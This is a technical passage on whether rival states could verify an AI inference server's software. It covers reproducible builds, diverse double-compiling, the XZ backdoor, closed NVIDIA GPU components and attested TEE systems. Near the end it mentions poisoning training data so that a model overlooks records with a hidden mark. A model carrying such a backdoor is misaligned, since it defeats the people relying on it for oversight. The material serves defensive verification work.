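1. Compile GCC's source with the suspect GCC binary. The result should equal the suspect binary. If it doesn't, the build is not reproducible, or the source is not the right one, and someone has to fix that first.
2. Compile the same source with Clang. Call the result X. It should behave as GCC does, but its bytes differ, because Clang generates different machine code.
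3. Compile GCC's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with the suspect binary.

X and the suspect binary should be two translations of the same program. If they are, they produce the same output from the same input, so Y matches the suspect binary bit for bit. If the suspect binary contains Thompson's attack, Clang should not insert the attack into X, so Y will be free of it and will not match the suspect binary.

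The argument assumes that Clang translates GCC's source correctly, that GCC's output does not depend on chance or on behavior the language leaves unspecified, and that the computer, operating system and comparison program used for the test do not interfere. Clang may have backdoors of its own, as long as none plants the matching attack in GCC. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) gives Wheeler's formal proof and reports trials on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler that already contained an attack of this kind.

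The method suits rival states unusually well because each can run the test domestically with a second compiler it chooses, even a secret one, and neither has to trust the other's compiler. To get a corrupted GCC past both tests, an attacker would have to corrupt both second compilers in a matching way.

#### Starting from a few hundred bytes

The other approach does without a ready-made compiler. The builder starts with a program, called the seed, that is small enough for a person to check every byte by hand. In the Guix version, the seed does little more than read pairs of hexadecimal digits and write the corresponding bytes. The builder uses it to make a slightly more convenient tool from commented source, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, the small compiler TCC, an old version of GCC, and finally a current one. Every stage after the seed has source code that people can read.

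Bootstrap seeds have shrunk quickly. Lamb and Zacchiroli reported a 6-kilobyte seed in 2021, and Brousseau gives 387 bytes for StageX. An engineer from each state could decode a program that small on paper in a day or so and type it in themselves.

Building from the seed requires trusting more than the seed itself. An existing operating system and processor have to run it, and Guix also uses a prebuilt copy of Guile, the language of its build scripts, to run the first steps. The stages between the seed and the final compiler also contain a large amount of source code, including old compilers that few people have any other reason to read. Diverse double-compiling avoids most of that reading but requires trusting the second compiler. Two states willing to do the work could combine the two methods by running the build from the seed on different processors and operating systems and checking that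 the final compilers match.

Neither approach works on a compiler whose source the vendor keeps secret.

### Debian's new rule

Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, is the largest test of how far ordinary software can meet the standard. It has worked on reproducibility since about 2014. For years its policy was that packages "should" build reproducibly. In May 2026 Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages", and that its software had begun enforcing this the day before.

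Debian enforces reproducibility when packages enter "testing", the collection that will become its next release, forky. It now keeps out new packages that its service cannot reproduce and blocks updates that would make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages that were already in testing and have never been reproduced can stay. Gevers (2026), who announced the rule, wrote in a follow-up message that maintainers can request an exception by explaining why they cannot fix the problem. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, adds that the team can ignore results for particular processor types and that the installer's special packages were exempt at the time.

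Levsen's talk, given the day the blocking began, lists the rates at which the service could rebuild the packages Debian actually distributes:

| Collection | Packages reproduced | Source packages with failures |
|---|---|---|
| forky, for standard Intel and AMD processors | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, packages common to all processors | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky, for RISC-V processors | 91.6% | 338 |
| trixie (the current release), for standard Intel and AMD processors | 95.6% | 803 |
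| trixie security updates, same processors | 82.7% | 15 |

The last row covers few packages, but they are the ones a server operator would want to install in a hurry.

Debian also has an older and harsher test, which builds each package twice on machines set up to differ as much as possible. The second machine's clock runs 18 months ahead, for instance, and its files appear in reverse order. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages as passing on standard processors, with 3.3% giving different output and most of the rest failing to build. This test is good at finding fragile packages, but only the other test, which repeats the official build from a record of its exact inputs, can reveal a break-in on Debian's build machines.

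According to the project's May report, even the harsh test had been building GCC without two kinds of optimization that the real package uses, one of which tunes the compiler using measurements from trial runs. A developer switched both back on "to avoid giving a false sense of reproducibility".

Even when 97% of packages are reproducible, the rest can weaken attestation. Levsen shows a Debian machine on which 60 of the 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. Two states could still assemble identical disk images from Debian's own package files and get the same root hash, but they would not know whether those 60 packages came from the published source. If they compiled everything themselves, a different timestamp in any of the 60 would change the root hash and therefore the measurement. An inference server needs far fewer packages than a developer's computer, so the practical course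 is to drop most of the 60 and make the rest reproducible.

Lamb and Zacchiroli saw no insurmountable obstacle to 100% reproducibility, only a shortage of volunteer time. In July, Levsen (2026, *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there*) proposed that the Debian release after forky should have no unreproducible packages in its main collection. The slides leave the dates for a formal policy change open and list a 99% target for version 45 of Fedora, another large distribution.

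### Which source, exactly

A reproducible build of malicious source gives everyone the same malicious binary. The backdoor found in XZ Utils in 2024 shows how hard it can be to define "the source". XZ Utils is a set of compression tools on nearly every Linux system, and several distributions load its library, liblzma, into their remote login program. An attacker spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, then used the library to plant a backdoor into those machines.

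*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) recounts how the attacker stored the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Such files are opaque, and nobody expects to read them. The scripts that generate the build system contained the instructions for extracting the code and linking it into the library. One crucial script was not in the repository but only in the release tarball, the archive that the project's maintainers packed by hand and that distributions downloaded.

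If Debian had rebuilt the package from the backdoored xz 5.6.1 tarball, the result could have matched the distributed package exactly, backdoor included. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) also notes that reproducibility does not help when the starting tarball is compromised. A build from the repository, which was also called "xz 5.6.1 source", would have produced a clean library, and the mismatch would have been a reason to investigate.

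The same gap exists in Python packaging, where the poisoned litellm release of March 2026 had no counterpart in the project's repository. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that matches published packages to repository commits by their contents. Among 2,984 widely used Python packages, matching by version label worked for 85%. For the rest, reviewers would have had to search more than 10 million commits, which VCAligner cut to under 65,000. Giraud reported the March 2026 launch of debaudit, a related Debian service that checks the integrity of source packages.

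Two parties who want to freeze a release should agree on one complete set of files from the repository, including the build scripts, test data and compiler settings, and identify it by a strong hash. A name and version number are not enough. Git commit identifiers are a start, but most repositories still compute them with SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed collisions, so the parties should add a SHA-256 hash of the files. They should leave out generated scripts and regenerate them from source during the build.

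The build can also limit what each file can affect. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes running each phase in its own sandbox, so that the compiler can read only source code and the test files become available only after compilation. This would have kept the xz payload, which was hidden in test files, out of the compiled library. The sandbox would not stop a backdoor written as plain C in the main source folder, but an attacker would still have to get that code past reviewers.

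## Which parts of the GPU software stack can be rebuilt from source

NVIDIA keeps the source code of much of its GPU software secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild those parts. The table covers an NVIDIA inference server from the chip up to the model, as of late 2026.

| Layer | Source code | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Who signs or publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Closed | No | NVIDIA signs it, and the GPU checks the signature |
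| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Public for every release | Yes, apart from some firmware inside them | NVIDIA ships a compiled copy; builders can sign their own |
| User-mode driver and CUDA runtime | Closed | No | NVIDIA |
| cuBLAS (matrix arithmetic) and cuDNN (neural-network routines) | Closed | No | NVIDIA |
| The compilers nvcc and ptxas | Closed | No | NVIDIA |
| PyTorch | Public | They can compile it, but the CUDA version needs NVIDIA's closed compilers and libraries | The PyTorch project |
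| Triton (a language and compiler for GPU kernels) | Public | They can compile it, but it normally relies on ptxas | The Triton project |
| vLLM and SGLang (inference engines) | Public | As for PyTorch | Each project |
| Weights | None | Only by repeating the training | The model's developer |

NVIDIA's driver consists of kernel modules and a user-mode driver. Linux loads the kernel modules into the core of the operating system. The user-mode driver is a library named libcuda that runs inside every program that uses the GPU.

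The kernel modules are the most open part that NVIDIA supplies. NVIDIA publishes their source with each driver release. Confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs already use this open version because NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires it. The installer contains a compiled copy, but a builder can leave that out and compile the modules from the same release's source.

Some of this layer is still hidden. In the notes to an earlier release, NVIDIA explains that it shares the code with its proprietary driver and processes it before publication, so reviewers do not see exactly what the engineers wrote. The public repository also contains firmware boot loaders in binary form, according to a commit message quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Compiling the modules copies these loaders into the result unchanged. According to the same message,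 NVIDIA has split the driver's management code between the main processor and the GSP, a control processor on the GPU. NVIDIA releases the GSP's share only as a binary.

The user-mode driver is a bigger problem for an AI verifier because libcuda runs inside the inference engine's process and can read every record the engine handles. A security study by Gu and colleagues illustrates how the missing source limits analysis. They examined six kinds of data path between the confidential VM and the GPU. On a path that runs through the open modules, they found that the driver encrypts its commands but leaves the metadata around them readable and modifiable, so a malicious host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. For the CUDA path, they could not determine whether the data's confidentiality or integrity was protected.

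Closed compilers also affect the open layers above them. NVIDIA's nvcc translates a GPU kernel into PTX, a readable intermediate language, and ptxas translates PTX into machine code for a particular GPU. A backdoor in ptxas could insert malicious code into the compiled GPU kernels of PyTorch and vLLM, even if their source is clean. Wheeler's double-compiling test cannot detect such a backdoor without the source of ptxas.

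Open-source compilers can do the first step, compiling source code to PTX. GCC's *Nvidia PTX Options* lists targets up to sm_89, one generation short of the H100's sm_90, and LLVM can also produce PTX. Closed-source software, either ptxas or a similar compiler inside the driver, normally then translates the PTX into machine code.

The inference engines can also bring in closed code. Both vLLM and SGLang can call FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, and NVIDIA has supplied some of FlashInfer's kernels for its Blackwell GPUs only in compiled form. Reviewers therefore have to check both an engine's repository and the files the engine downloads.

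### Why an owner cannot run modified firmware

The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the chain of checks that enforces this on the H100. Code built into the chip at manufacture checks the firmware of a security processor, which then checks the first of two GSP images from the driver. The first image checks and starts the second, which runs the GPU.

Outsiders cannot check this firmware because source is missing, not because the firmware is signed. If NVIDIA published all the source and the build were reproducible, anyone could compile the firmware and compare it with NVIDIA's file, excluding the signature. If the bytes matched, NVIDIA's signature would also be valid for the compiled copy.

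The signature prevents the two states from running firmware they have modified. If they corrected a flaw or removed an unwanted debugging function, the new file would have a different hash and would need a new signature, which only NVIDIA can provide. The GPU will not start the file without it. Even a rebuild that differed from the original only in a timestamp would fail. Both states would therefore depend on NVIDIA for every repair. The signature also gives them some protection, because the state that hosts the machine cannot install altered firmware of its own.

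The builders can hold the signing key for Linux's kernel modules themselves. By default, though, a kernel build that signs its modules generates a new key, so two builds differ. The Linux kernel's documentation describes the usual fix, which is to keep the signatures in separate files. The first build includes only the key's public certificate, and a second build attaches the signatures once the key's holder has made them. The two states could jointly control a single key, or keep the modules unsigned on the measured disk image, whose root hash already covers them.

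### An identical image is not the same as compiled source

Two engineers can produce identical disk images from prebuilt packages. In their FOSDEM talk, Poll and Meyer recommend recording the exact version of every distribution package in a lockfile, assembling the image in a sandbox and restricting what the build may do. As with Debian's unreproducible packages, matching root hashes would not show that each package was built from its published source, and some packages have no public source.

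openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the build files for an AI service that runs in TEEs, describes a "minimal and fully reproducible Linux image". The image contains Ubuntu, NVIDIA's drivers and vLLM. Outsiders may well be able to reassemble it byte for byte, but they cannot compile all of it, because half of NVIDIA's driver has no public source. *OpenPcc* goes further and states that its entire image is reproducible from public source. Its server runs NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 and CUDA 13.2, so the claim cannot be true for the whole image, whatever happens with the Debian packages underneath.

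The difference matters because the two checks detect different attacks. Suppose someone adds the twenty malicious lines from the earlier example at one of these points:

| Where the lines enter | Effect on reassembling the image | Effect on compiling from source |
|---|---|---|
| In the finished image, after the supplier downloaded the official packages | The root hashes differ | The root hashes differ |
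| On the machine that compiled the official vLLM package | The root hashes match | The rebuilt package differs |
| In NVIDIA's libcuda | The root hashes match | Nobody outside NVIDIA can run this check |
| In vLLM's public source | The root hashes match | The rebuilt package matches, and only reviewers can find the lines |

A server with closed CUDA libraries can meet only the weaker standard. This is still useful, because both states would know that they were examining the same bytes and that nobody had altered the packages between the vendor and the machine. If they chose a driver that NVIDIA had released to all its customers before anyone planned the AI verifier, NVIDIA could not have tailored it to them, but the driver could still contain a general-purpose backdoor.

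*Reproducible Machine Learning Workflows for Scientists with Pixi* describes how to install the whole CUDA stack, from compilers to libraries, from the public package repository conda-forge and pin every package by its hash. Conda-forge distributes the closed-source components as binaries, so pinning their hashes ensures that the files stay the same but doesn't show what the code in them does.

A project can also publish its source without offering either kind of rebuild. Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes the system behind Chutes AI, which runs AI models on GPUs owned by independent operators. Anyone can read the code of its confidential VMs and download the list of measurements the company accepts. The company says it is still working on reproducible builds, so outsiders have to trust its claim that the measurements come from the published code.

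### Why two CUDA builds differ

Even with a closed-source compiler, two states might be able to compile vLLM and PyTorch separately and get the same bytes. Their builds would need to match each other, but not the packages that the projects publish.

In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum compiled one tiny file twice with nvcc 12.6 and got two different hashes. The file, foo.cu, defined a single constant inside an anonymous namespace, a C++ construct for names that other files should not see. To keep such names distinct when files are joined, nvcc adds a generated tag to each. These were the tags from the two runs:

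`432e6cba_6_foo_cu_a222da5b_37308`

`432e6cba_6_foo_cu_a222da5b_37378`

*Module ID & Registration*, a description of the compiler based on reverse engineering, explains how nvcc builds the tag. The first group is a checksum of the compiler options, and the 6 is the length of the file's name. a222da5b is another checksum, normally of a file's modification time and the working folder. The last number is the process ID, which the operating system gives to each running program. NVIDIA includes it so that two compilations running at the same time produce different tags.

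A second engineer who downloaded foo.cu to a different folder would usually get a different checksum and process ID. The constant has the same value in every version, but the measurement would still change, as it did with the compilation date.

nvcc's manual offers a remedy. With the option `--frandom-seed`, NVIDIA lets the builder supply a seed to replace the random numbers in generated names, and passes it on to GCC or Clang for the ordinary code. The manual makes users responsible for giving each file a different seed. The file's path within the repository would serve, since it is unique and the same for everyone.

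Other settings need attention too:

- nvcc puts temporary files in randomly named folders, and the names can end up in the output. The developer on the forum avoided this with an option that keeps the intermediate files.
- nvcc can divide GPU code into pieces and optimize them in parallel, using as many threads as the machine has. NVIDIA warns that an aggressive form of this can affect the speed of the compiled program, which suggests that the division affects the machine code. Builders should fix the number of threads or turn the feature off.
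- The default compression of GPU code can change from one version of nvcc to the next, so builders should name a method explicitly.
- A compiled library contains separate code for each GPU generation it supports. Both builders have to choose the same list.

The speed tests that make run-time compilation unpredictable can also affect builds done in advance. OpenXLA, the project that maintains the XLA compiler for machine-learning programs, says these tests can make two compilations of the same program give slightly different numerical results. A builder can either save the choices from one run and make later compilations stop with an error if a choice is missing, or turn off the timing and accept the default. If two states used saved choices, they would have to review and hash them as another input. That file should be easy to review because it only selects among versions the compiler can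 already produce.

NixOS maintains a recipe that compiles PyTorch from source with support for CUDA, AMD's ROCm or neither. Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* describes a system that compiles GPU kernels with Nix, on the grounds that Docker containers do not guarantee reproducible builds. *On nixpkgs and the "AI" (follow-up to 2023 Nix Developer Dialogues)* advises compiling every package with the same CUDA settings, because a library compiled for one version of PyTorch can crash with another. It also recommends compiling only for the GPU models in use, which shortens the build.

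Nix fixes the inputs and isolates the build, but nvcc's tags include a process ID, which comes from neither the source nor the package list. Two states would have to compile the whole stack several times, on deliberately different machines, and trace each remaining difference. The causes above all look fixable. Most of the work would be finding them in two very large codebases that change every week, which is a strong reason to do it once, for a frozen release.

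### More open alternatives

#### AMD's ROCm

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Its compilers and mathematical libraries are open source, and its kernel driver is part of Linux. Courtès (2024), in *HIP and AMD come to ROCm*, announced that AMD's engineers had contributed more than 100 ROCm packages to the Guix project's collection for scientific computing. In *Depend on guix-science-nonfree for all things CUDA*, however, Courtès moved the CUDA packages to a separate collection for non-free software.

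*PyTorch with ROCm*, a 2024 message to Guix's developers, reports a working build of PyTorch 2.2.1 with ROCm 6.0.2 on this base. The author first had to separate out the many other projects that PyTorch bundles with its own code. One ROCm component, rocMLIR, contains its own modified copy of the LLVM compiler, which reviewers would have to read in addition to the ordinary one. The author tested the result on only one type of consumer GPU and did not hold the ROCm packages to the same standard as PyTorch itself. The message is good evidence that outsiders can compile the stack, but not that two outsiders would get identical bytes or that the stack would run well on a data-center GPU.

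AMD's GPU firmware remains closed and signed. AMD GPUs cannot run ROCm programs without it, and Guix's default Linux kernel leaves out firmware of this kind. Open software alone would also not be enough for a relying party, which needs the GPU to protect its memory from the host and sign a report about its own state. Any performance penalty from openness is hard to measure, because a benchmark of AMD against NVIDIA compares the chips as well as the software.

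#### Open drivers for NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA's own open modules have only minor drawbacks. NVIDIA lists slower GPU start-up, longer delays on entering and leaving power-saving modes, and slightly higher power use in some cases, compared with the proprietary modules running without GSP firmware. It does not list slower calculation. These differences would matter little on a server that starts once and then runs for months.

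Nouveau, an independent open driver in Linux, replaces NVIDIA's kernel modules, but Phoronix notes that it can load the same closed GSP firmware. It also doesn't help with CUDA, since NVIDIA's user-mode driver works only with NVIDIA's modules of the same version.

tinygrad, a small open-source machine-learning framework, removes more. It generates its own GPU kernels, so it does not need cuBLAS or cuDNN, and its drivers for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs send work to the chip without libcuda or AMD's runtime library. NVIDIA's compiler is also optional, because tinygrad can use NAK, an open compiler from the graphics project Mesa that produces NVIDIA machine code directly. What stays closed is the firmware and the chip.

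Using such a driver in a confidential VM would take further work. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's user-mode driver obtains encryption keys from the kernel module and uses them to encrypt GPU kernels and data sent to the GPU. It can also sign commands. A replacement would have to do the same. Its developers could use the open kernel module as a guide to one side of the exchange, but they would have little documentation of the other. The replacement's speed would depend on how well the generated kernels suited the model and the GPU. The two states would have to measure that speed for their own AI verifier, because results from a consumer card without encryption would not apply.

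#### Running the model without a GPU

StageX, the distribution that takes the strictest approach, builds everything from a seed that is now 181 bytes. Its *Package Catalog* lists 446 packages, including Linux, the LLVM compiler, Python, the source project for the OVMF firmware, and llama.cpp, an inference engine in C and C++. It does not include CUDA, ROCm or PyTorch. Two states could therefore compile a complete inference server from source, provided the model ran on a CPU rather than a GPU.

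By a rough calculation, a server processor would run a model with 8 billion parameters about three times slower than an H100 GPU at best. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a processor has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory can read at most about 460 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 29 tokens a second for a single user. *OpenPcc* reports a measured speed of 88 tokens a second for a model of this size on an H100. The gap would widen with many requests at once, because the GPU can use each weight it reads for all of them.

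A factor of three might be acceptable for an AI verifier that examines a few records a day. Model size is the more serious limit. A model with 70 billion parameters would produce about three tokens a second on the same processor, and a model capable of judging training logs or code might have to be even larger.

### Weights have a hash but no source

For model weights, the nearest equivalent to source code is everything that went into training them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software down to CUDA, and the hardware, including the GPU type and how the GPUs are connected. Without all of these, an outsider cannot check whether published weights came from the training the developer describes. The most complete level of a widely used openness standard asks for 17 components, including the raw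 data and intermediate versions, but meeting it does not guarantee that a second training run will produce identical weights.

Rounding is part of the reason that repeating a training run can produce different weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A GPU keeps more digits but still rounds, and it adds numbers on thousands of small processors at once. If the order of the additions depends on which processor finishes first, the last digits vary from run to run. Training feeds each result into the next step, so a tiny early difference eventually changes every weight.

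Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order. In a 2019 presentation, NVIDIA described training a vision model for self-driving cars with exactly repeatable results on millions of examples, which made training 6% slower on one GPU. One fault, which made two runs diverge at unpredictable points every few thousand steps, took a long time to track down. It persisted when an engineer changed the graphics card and vanished when the engineer updated the driver. A closed layer of the stack had been changing the weights, though the slides list several possible causes without settling on one. Hatta also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded and replayed the sources of randomness and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

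Those runs were far smaller than the training of a large language model, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. To make such a run reproducible, the developer would have to:

1. store all the training data, with hashes, and the exact order in which the model saw it;
2. freeze the code, settings, random seeds and every library and driver;
3. use only GPU kernels that add numbers in a fixed order;
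4. record how the work was divided among GPUs, including every change after a hardware failure;
5. save the complete state of the training at regular intervals.

The two states may also lack access to the same GPUs. Ortega, Decker and Boneville of Gensyn point out that the usual settings give repeatable results only on the same type of hardware. Their software replaces supported operations with versions meant to give the same results across GPU types. NVIDIA's CUB library now includes such a version of one basic operation, summing many numbers. A training run uses many other operations, and the results of all of them would have to match to the last bit across GPU types.

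The fifth item on the list would let inspectors avoid repeating the whole run. They could load one saved state, repeat the training up to the next, and compare hashes. If the saved states divided the run into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 50 chosen at random would take 5% of the original computation. It would have a 5% chance of finding a single altered interval, so spot checks are much more likely to catch widespread cheating than one well-placed change.

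Repeating the training exactly would show only that the weights came from the stated data and code. If someone had planted documents in the training data that teach the model to overlook records with a hidden mark, both states would get the same compromised weights and matching hashes.

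## How many attested systems outsiders can rebuild

Most of the software that runs in TEEs never uses a GPU, so NVIDIA's closed libraries don't prevent outsiders from rebuilding it. Even so, outsiders can rebuild very little of it. Wilde and colleagues tried to do so in what they describe as the first systematic study of the question.

They took candidates from a public GitHub list of 232 open-source projects for SGX and from 35 products in Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine. They kept active software that runs in a TEE or goes into something that does, and that customers can buy without first negotiating with the vendor. A single code change since January 2020 was enough to count as active, provided the developers had not archived the project or marked it as unfit for production.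 This left 115 systems, with 95 from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, including one that appeared in both. If a product supported several TEEs, each version counted separately.

A rebuild requires source code to compile and a reference value to compare with the result. The reference value can be a published measurement or one that anyone can compute from a released binary.

| What the developers publish | Deployments |
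|---|---|
| Source code and a reference value | 27 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| A reference value only | 7 |
| Neither | 22 |

So 88 of the 115, or 77%, failed before anyone had compiled anything. (The paper's abstract gives this share as 80%, which does not fit the counts.)

For the other 27, the researchers followed the public build instructions. They compiled 25, but the other two needed libraries that were no longer available. Seven of the 25 gave the right measurement. The researchers then wrote to the developers of the 20 that had failed. Nine teams replied, and their help produced three more matches. The total was ten matches, or 8.7% of the 115 and 37% of the 27.

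An ordinary customer, who has only what the vendor publishes, could have reproduced only the first seven, or 6.1% of the 115. Two states negotiating over an AI verifier could insist on source code and a reference value, so the 88 failures are weak evidence about their own chances. Some of the 59 projects that publish only source might well build reproducibly, but nobody can check. The 37% and the record of the nine teams that replied are closer to the states' situation, although only three of those nine projects ended in a match.

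### Build tools and types of TEE

Academic prototypes made up 31 of the deployments. None was reproducible, and only one came with a reference value. Wilde and colleagues therefore left them out when they compared build systems:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| A ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| A Dockerfile (a recipe for such an image) | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
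| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and obtained p = 0.012. If the build system made no difference, a pattern at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since one more success or failure among the seven projects in the top row would change that row's success rate by 14 percentage points. Teams that choose Nix also tend to care about reproducibility already, so Nix may not explain the whole difference.

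The same test showed no significant difference between types of TEE (p = 0.099). The rates were 9.2% for SGX, 28.6% for AMD SEV-SNP and zero for Intel TDX. With 14 SEV-SNP projects and three TDX projects, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so Wilde and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is independent of the TEE is too strong. All four SEV-SNP projects that offered both source and a reference value matched at the first attempt, compared with three of 22 for SGX.

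### Why the rebuilds failed

Many of the failures had ordinary causes. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs shared databases and ledgers in TEEs, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The measurement matched once the developers supplied the name of the folder in which Microsoft's build machines had compiled CCF.

Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves, was harder to rebuild. Its documentation names Ubuntu 22.04 as a supported platform, but the developers had built the official release on Debian 11. To match it, the researchers needed the developers to tell them the operating system, exact library versions, compiler options and environment variables. They could not do the same for Ternoa, a blockchain project, because its developers no longer knew all the libraries used in their release.

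In other cases the design made a match impossible. The SGX editions of the MongoDB database and the NGINX web server generate a new security certificate during every build and store it among the measured files, so no two builds can match, even on the same machine. The developers could have avoided this by sending the certificate to the enclave after attestation, but generating it during the build made the software easier to deploy.

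Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, publishes the source of its SGX enclave but tells operators to use the official binary, which the developers sign with a secret key. SGX keeps the signature separate from the measured code, so signing alone should not change the measurement. Wilde and colleagues list an "embedded secret" as the reason outsiders cannot reproduce the build, which is a likelier explanation. Customers can read the code but have to trust the developers that the enclave runs it.

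Secret Network's newer product for confidential VMs comes with rebuild instructions. On SEV-SNP, the rebuild matched. On TDX, the initial measurement (MRTD) and one of the four runtime registers matched, but the other three did not. The researchers first suspected that the instructions for computing the values were incomplete, but then thought this unlikely because they had used the same command on the official files and their own. The developers did not reply. A client that compares only MRTD, like the one described in *OpenPcc*, would have treated this rebuild as a full match.

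Developers of 11 of the 17 unreproducible projects never explained the mismatch. The researchers examined two of these by hand. Repeated builds of MobileCoin, a payment network, gave the same result at different times and on three file systems, but never matched the official measurement. The build output of Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX, depended on both the build folder and the file system. The researchers recovered the original folder name from the published binary and rebuilt the program there, but it still did not match. Without the developers' build records, a skilled team can spend a long time ruling out causes and still not know whether the remaining difference is harmless.

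CCF and Secret Network are the most encouraging cases. The researchers could not rebuild either one's SGX product on their own. The developers later decided that reproducibility mattered, and both SEV-SNP products could be rebuilt with public instructions.

### What developers told the researchers

Wilde and colleagues also sent 62 invitations to maintainers of SGX projects, and 12 took part, 11 in conversation and one in writing. About half worked in universities. Five called reproducibility essential to security, but only one treated it as enough of a priority to hold back a release that failed a reproducibility test. Eight said it had little or no priority in their projects.

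Part of the trouble was the word "reproducible", which seven participants took to mean that other people could repeat published results. Only three described it as getting the same binary from the same source. Six complained that they did not control the build environment, which often belongs to another team. One said that companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower".

The effort does not seem prohibitive. One participant's organization assigned a full-time employee to a finished project, and the work took five or six weeks. The participant who treated reproducibility as a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. That participant's customers liked the idea until they learned what checking a build involves, and then settled for "a checkbox". The interviews covered only twelve self-selected people, so they cannot establish how common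 these views are, but they help explain why so few projects fix problems that have known solutions.

One participant raised a problem that applies to any attested service. After an urgent security fix, outsiders need the new source immediately to rebuild the program, but attackers can compare it with the old source and find the vulnerability before everyone has installed the fix. This would be less of a problem for two states running one frozen release under joint control than for a public service, because the states could exchange the fix privately.

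### From SGX programs to GPU inference

SGX accounts for 95 of the 115 deployments, and none of the 27 that the researchers tried to rebuild is an inference engine. The failure rates therefore apply much less well to inference software than the causes of failure do. A vLLM server also has build folders, forgotten libraries and certificates, and many more of each.

An inference server has far more software inside its measured boundary than a typical enclave, and some of that software is closed source. One participant thought that the larger trusted computing base of TDX and SEV-SNP made reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". The four SEV-SNP successes are evidence against this, but none of them shows that a server with a GPU can be built reproducibly. One of the four, TamaGo, is a version of Go for programs that run without an operating system, so it is very different from a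 CUDA server.

However, the sample includes old prototypes that no one was meant to rely on. A company selling confidential inference has more reason to make its builds checkable, so it makes sense to look at those companies directly.

### Confidential inference services

*OpenPcc* grades seven systems, including its own, on whether outsiders can rebuild them. To get full marks, a provider must publish the source and build settings of every binary inside the trusted boundary. The table compares these grades with what outsiders could obtain in late 2026 and adds Meta's service for WhatsApp, which the paper does not grade.

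| System | Grade in *OpenPcc* | What outsiders can obtain | Can they rebuild the whole attested image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Half | Released binaries and the source of some components | No |
| Google Private AI Compute | None | An outside firm's review | No |
| Anthropic | None | A design paper, not a service | There is no image |
| THOR, SPRINT and an SGX runtime (academic) | Full | Research code | Not shown |
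| OpenPcc | Full | A prototype | No |
| Meta Private Processing | Not graded | Binaries, for approved researchers | No |

#### Apple

Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on Apple devices. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download the binaries of each release, run them in a virtual machine on a Mac, and modify and debug them. Apple publishes source code only for "certain key components".

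In June 2026 Apple extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs and Intel TDX processors in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live machines, but it does not promise full source code or a way to rebuild the images. Google Cloud lists "open-source transparency" among the features of its side of the system, but NVIDIA's libraries would still be closed even if the host software were open.

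*OpenPcc*'s half mark is a reasonable grade for openness. Researchers can search a published binary for backdoors, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* originally required that it be possible to "constrain and analyze all the components" on which the guarantees critically depend. But a relying party who wants to recompute the measurement from reviewed source needs more than a partial set of source files.

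#### Google

*OpenPcc* states that Google publishes neither binaries nor source for Private AI Compute, which runs on AMD processors and Google's own AI chips. This is slightly overstated, because the service encrypts connections with a protocol from Oak, a Google project whose code is public. But Oak is only one part of the system, and a relying party would need the rest.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* refers readers to a review by the security firm NCC Group (2025), which examined the source code of the server that receives users' requests and the method for matching binaries to a public log. The review is evidence from a competent firm about part of the code, but it does not let outsiders connect that source to the running binary themselves. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) has since announced a layer that keeps users'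 data between sessions, which adds to the code that must be reviewed and rebuilt.

#### Anthropic and the academic systems

Anthropic's zero has a different explanation. The paper it wrote with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and does not describe a deployed service, so there was no binary to publish. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source, and the first method they list for checking the binary is a fully reproducible build, in which compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image are all reproducible. If that is not possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or using a binary that a third party has already checked in one of these ways.

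The three academic systems get full marks because *OpenPcc* wrongly infers from their open source that their builds are "reproducible by construction." Of the 115 deployments in Wilde and colleagues' study, 86 had public source, but only ten were reproducible.

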